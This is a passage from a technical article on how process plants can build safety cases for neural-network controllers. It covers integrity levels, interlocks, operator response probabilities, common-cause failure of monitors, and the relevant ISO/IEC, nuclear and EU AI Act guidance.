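| Serious or minor injuries, or damage of 10 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | AISL 0.2 |
| Very slight injury, or damage below 10 million yen | Full assessment | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
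| The same, but the people at risk could easily avoid it | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

"Full assessment" means the company has to use the functional safety standards to work out which SIL the trained component would need, or else change the design. The council prohibited companies from giving a trained component any safety function of SIL 2 or higher, citing the state of international discussion in March 2021. A component that needs SIL 1 gets AISL 1, the strictest level in the guideline, but meeting AISL 1 doesn't make it acceptable as a SIL 1 device.

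The level determines how much work the developers must do on data, testing and maintenance. Suppose a wrong steam command could cause 5 million yen of damage. If the network controls the valve in closed loop, the company needs a full assessment. If an operator confirms each command, the network only has to meet AISL 0.2, and if the operator just takes its output into account, AISL 0.1 is enough. The company may do less work on the same network in the last two cases because an operator considers its output before the valve moves.

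The council's definitions of the three grades don't cover whether that person could recognise a bad command. AIST's table comes closer, because its middle grade covers cases where a person monitoring the system can take avoiding action, and someone who can't see an error can't avoid it. A company that applies the plant guideline could address this by measuring how many deliberately inserted errors its operators catch, and claiming the easier grade only if they catch most of them.

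The severity scale can also understate losses. Direct damage includes repairs, cleaning and emergency response but not lost product, and companies may choose whether to count indirect losses, so a controller that spoiled a batch every week could be placed in the bottom row of the table. However, the council considers it necessary to count indirect losses if the company introduced the system partly to prevent them.

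### Limits and interlocks outside the network

The council says plant owners tend to demand 100 percent accuracy from AI because they are used to aiming for 100 percent safety. It considers such accuracy hard to achieve in principle, since data are only samples of reality, so it wants most of the protection to come from outside the network.

An "external safety mechanism" limits or overwrites the network's output. If engineers designed it based on a SIL assessment and it runs all the time, the network's required level drops by one step, for example from AISL 0.2 to 0.1. The council treats interlocks separately, as safety systems independent of anything that uses machine learning. An interlock can lower the assumed severity of a wrong output, sometimes enough that the network no longer has to meet any special requirement for avoiding harm. Engineers have to justify both kinds of protection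 by conventional methods, which don't require them to understand the network.

The toy controller shows how much these protections differ. Suppose an output limit lets the steam valve open by at most three points a minute and never beyond 60 percent. In state D the network commands an increase of two points, which the limit allows. If it repeats the command every minute, starting from 40 percent, the valve reaches 60 percent after ten minutes and stays there, although no feed is arriving. The limit caps the steam but does not detect the danger. An interlock that shuts off the steam when the liquid at the bottom runs low would stop this, and engineers can test it by lowering the level or simulating the signal.

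However, an interlock covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw, and it doesn't work every time. The accident rate also depends on how often the plant needs it:

$$\text{accidents per year} = \text{demands per year} \times \text{chance that the interlock fails on demand}$$

Suppose the liquid runs dangerously low once in ten years under manual control, and the interlock fails on one demand in 100. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. If a new controller lets the liquid run low once a year, the rate rises to about once in 100 years, even with the same interlock. So besides showing that its interlocks remain in force, a company needs evidence of how often the controller will require them to act, first from a simulator and then from operation in advisory mode.

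### When can an operator count as protection?

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) points out that the functional safety definitions in IEC 61508 explicitly include non-technical measures. An operator's response to a warning can therefore be part of a safety case, but only if four conditions hold for each danger the response is supposed to prevent.

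The error has to be visible. In state D, a low-flow alarm reveals the error, but a trained-range indicator based on the hidden layer doesn't. A misread temperature, however, might show up only in a probe reading.

The operator needs enough time to make a correction and for the column to respond to it. exida's figure of a 90 percent chance of success assumes more than 20 minutes. If the bottom of a column could boil dry 15 minutes after the feed stops, a safety case couldn't use that figure, however clear the explanation on the screen.

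The operator has to know what to do. Crews can practise the action in a message such as "Feed lost: close the steam valve", but an attribution chart that gives temperature a score of +2 does not specify an action to practise.

The warning also has to work when the controller fails. This condition is the hardest for hidden-layer signals to meet.

If all the steps must succeed, their probabilities multiply:

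$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{warned}) \times P(\text{noticed and believed}) \times P(\text{in time}) \times P(\text{right action})$$

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have succeeded. Suppose the system warns of 95 percent of dangerous moves, the operator notices and believes 90 percent of those warnings, and the last two steps each succeed 95 percent of the time. The operator then stops 77 percent of the dangerous moves and misses 23 percent, while a SIL 1 protection may miss no more than 10 percent. Four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed 97.4 percent of the time to meet that limit. The 90 percent figure for believing warnings is also generous, because few of a typical monitor's warnings are real.

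In advisory mode a missed warning is less dangerous, because the valve doesn't move until the operator accepts the command. The weak point is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's recommendations too readily. A company that claims its operators reject nine out of ten dangerous recommendations needs to have measured this with recommendations that were dangerous, since years of good advice provide almost no evidence about the rejection rate.

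### A monitor that fails along with its controller

In a common-cause failure, one fault disables two protections at once. If two level alarms in a plant use the same sensor, a broken sensor disables both, so the second alarm adds very little protection. A monitor on the controller's hidden layer has the same problem. It reads the activations that the controller's network computes from the same sensor readings, and compares them with activations from the network's training data.

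A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $\beta$ be the share of dangerous moves whose cause also blinds the monitor, such as a drifting thermometer or a discarded feed reading, and let $q$ be the share of the other dangerous moves that the monitor misses. The total share it misses is then

$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,q$$

Suppose engineers test the monitor only on faults it can detect, and it misses 5 percent of them. If the controller makes one dangerous move a year, they might expect the monitor to miss one every 20 years. But if 30 percent of dangerous moves have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, it misses 33.5 percent overall, or about one every three years. Reducing its miss rate on detectable faults to 1 percent would only lower the overall rate to 30.7 percent, so engineers would gain far more by removing the shared causes.

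Running the monitor on a separate computer removes only the causes of failure that lie in the first computer, so it is useful to ask which parts the two systems share.

| Check | Shared with the controller | Example of a fault that gets past both |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor or probe on the hidden layer | Sensors, hidden layer, training data | The network ignores a missing feed |
| Range check on the inputs | Sensors | A thermometer drifts but stays plausible |
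| Comparison of forecasts with the plant's response | Sensors, sometimes the simulator | A drift so slow that each new reading looks right |
| Operator watching the usual screen | Sensors | The only thermometer has drifted |
| Interlock with its own sensor | Power supply, maintenance crew | The same technician calibrates both sensors wrongly |

Even the interlock shares some parts with the controller, but engineers can list those parts and deal with each one. They can't do this for a trained network and a monitor that reads it, because nobody has a complete list of what the network discards.

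The council asks for special attention to independence when an external safety mechanism is software. A hidden-layer monitor that only displays a warning wouldn't qualify as such a mechanism, because it neither limits nor overwrites the network's output. A monitor that handed control back to a PID loop would act on the output, but its designers would still have to show by conventional methods that it is safe enough. Checking the code that compares a distance with a threshold could take an afternoon. Showing that the distance is large whenever the plant is in danger would be much harder, because the distance depends on what the network has learned.

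Such a monitor could still make the plant safer by reducing how often the interlock has to act. If it helped operators or a fallback controller prevent half of those demands, the accident rate would fall by half. In a cautious safety case, the company would count that reduction only after observing it.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Mature functional safety standards offer little help with neural networks because, according to ISO/IEC, they don't cover AI and some forbid it. The ISO/IEC report covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A neural controller with separate interlocks is an example of the second.

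The report takes an order of priority from the IEC 61508 series, under which engineers should first make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. A screen that explains a network's decisions is closest to information for users, the lowest priority. The report is about protective devices and provides no method for using AI in the other two steps. The protective measures it covers include switching away from the AI when a detector finds a problem, a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, and redundancy. The report also has a short note on explainable AI.

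ISO/IEC link transparency to safety in one case, where science already describes how the important quantities depend on one another. Engineers can then build a transparent and sufficiently complete model and demonstrate that it meets functional safety requirements. This is difficult for a model trained on data from a process that nobody fully understands. A heat balance would fit the first case, but a network trained on two years of plant records usually would not. Adding a chart of attribution scores doesn't change this, because the network itself stays the same.

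A technical report can't impose requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will be a technical specification in three parts. Part 1, on requirements, entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 2 will give guidance, and the scope in the ISO/IEC proposal again includes conventional safety functions around an AI system. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

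So far, nuclear regulators have mostly published principles rather than rules. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the American, British and Canadian regulators say that how carefully a company must manage an AI system depends largely on the consequences of a failure and the system's degree of autonomy. These two factors resemble the axes of the Japanese table. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from several countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They want companies to build human oversight and fail-safe behaviour into any AI they connect to operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment.

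The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making explanation a legal duty. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Neither article requires information from hidden layers or any other specific kind of explanation. A provider might satisfy both with clear instructions, a warning when inputs fall outside the training range, and a stop button, if operators could use these to judge the output.

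The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws. A controller that saves steam in a petrochemical column, with separate interlocks beneath it, may well fall outside this category. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as energy supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

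### Explainable networks or safe use of unexplained ones

One position is that a controller should be used only if it can be explained. The best argument for this is that tests cover only the conditions somebody tried, whereas an engineer who knows how a controller works can predict what it will do in others. For example, anyone who reads the toy controller's formula can see that it will not respond to a falling feed, even if the feed has never fallen. ISO/IEC warn that training can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions, where such predictions would be valuable. Interlocks also let many poor decisions through, and the operator remains answerable for them.

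The argument works only for explanations that allow such predictions. The toy controller's attribution scores are the same in state D as in state A, so an engineer who had only the scores could not make such a prediction. If a regulator required "an explanation" and accepted a chart of scores, companies would produce the chart and the fault would remain. The argument is much stronger as a reason to choose a controller that engineers can read in full, such as a small decision tree or an MPC program, whenever it performs nearly as well as the network.

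On the other view, nobody can explain the network, so engineers make its use safe by surrounding it with limits, interlocks and a fallback controller. A practical advantage of these protections is that they survive retraining. Engineers would have to repeat every probe, concept test and attribution check for each new version of the network, but the low-level trip would work as before. They would still have to check how often each new version triggers it.

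This position is weakest where engineers can't express the danger as a limit on something they measure, or where stopping is itself risky. Every trip also requires a restart, when temperatures and flows change quickly and people do more by hand. A company that relied on interlocks to catch an error-prone controller would lose production and have to restart more often.

The two positions conflict less when judged against a numerical safety target. Suppose a company tolerates one accident in 1,000 years, but its new controller lets the liquid run dangerously low once a year, and the interlock fails on one demand in 100. Without further protection, the plant has an accident about once in 100 years. The warning and operator response described above, which stop 77 percent of dangerous moves, would lengthen that to about 440 years. If 30 percent of those moves had a cause that also kept the monitor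 from detecting them, the figure would be about 220 years. Both figures fall short of the target. A second interlock that fails on one demand in ten would reach it, provided it had its own sensor and valve and shared no other cause of failure with the first.

Engineers could also reach the target by improving the network. If they found from its hidden layers or response curves that it does not respond to low feed, and retraining cut the dangerous episodes to one in ten years, the original interlock would be enough. They would have used the explanation to find what to fix, but the evidence for the safety case would be the count of dangerous episodes with the retrained controller, first in simulation and then in the plant.
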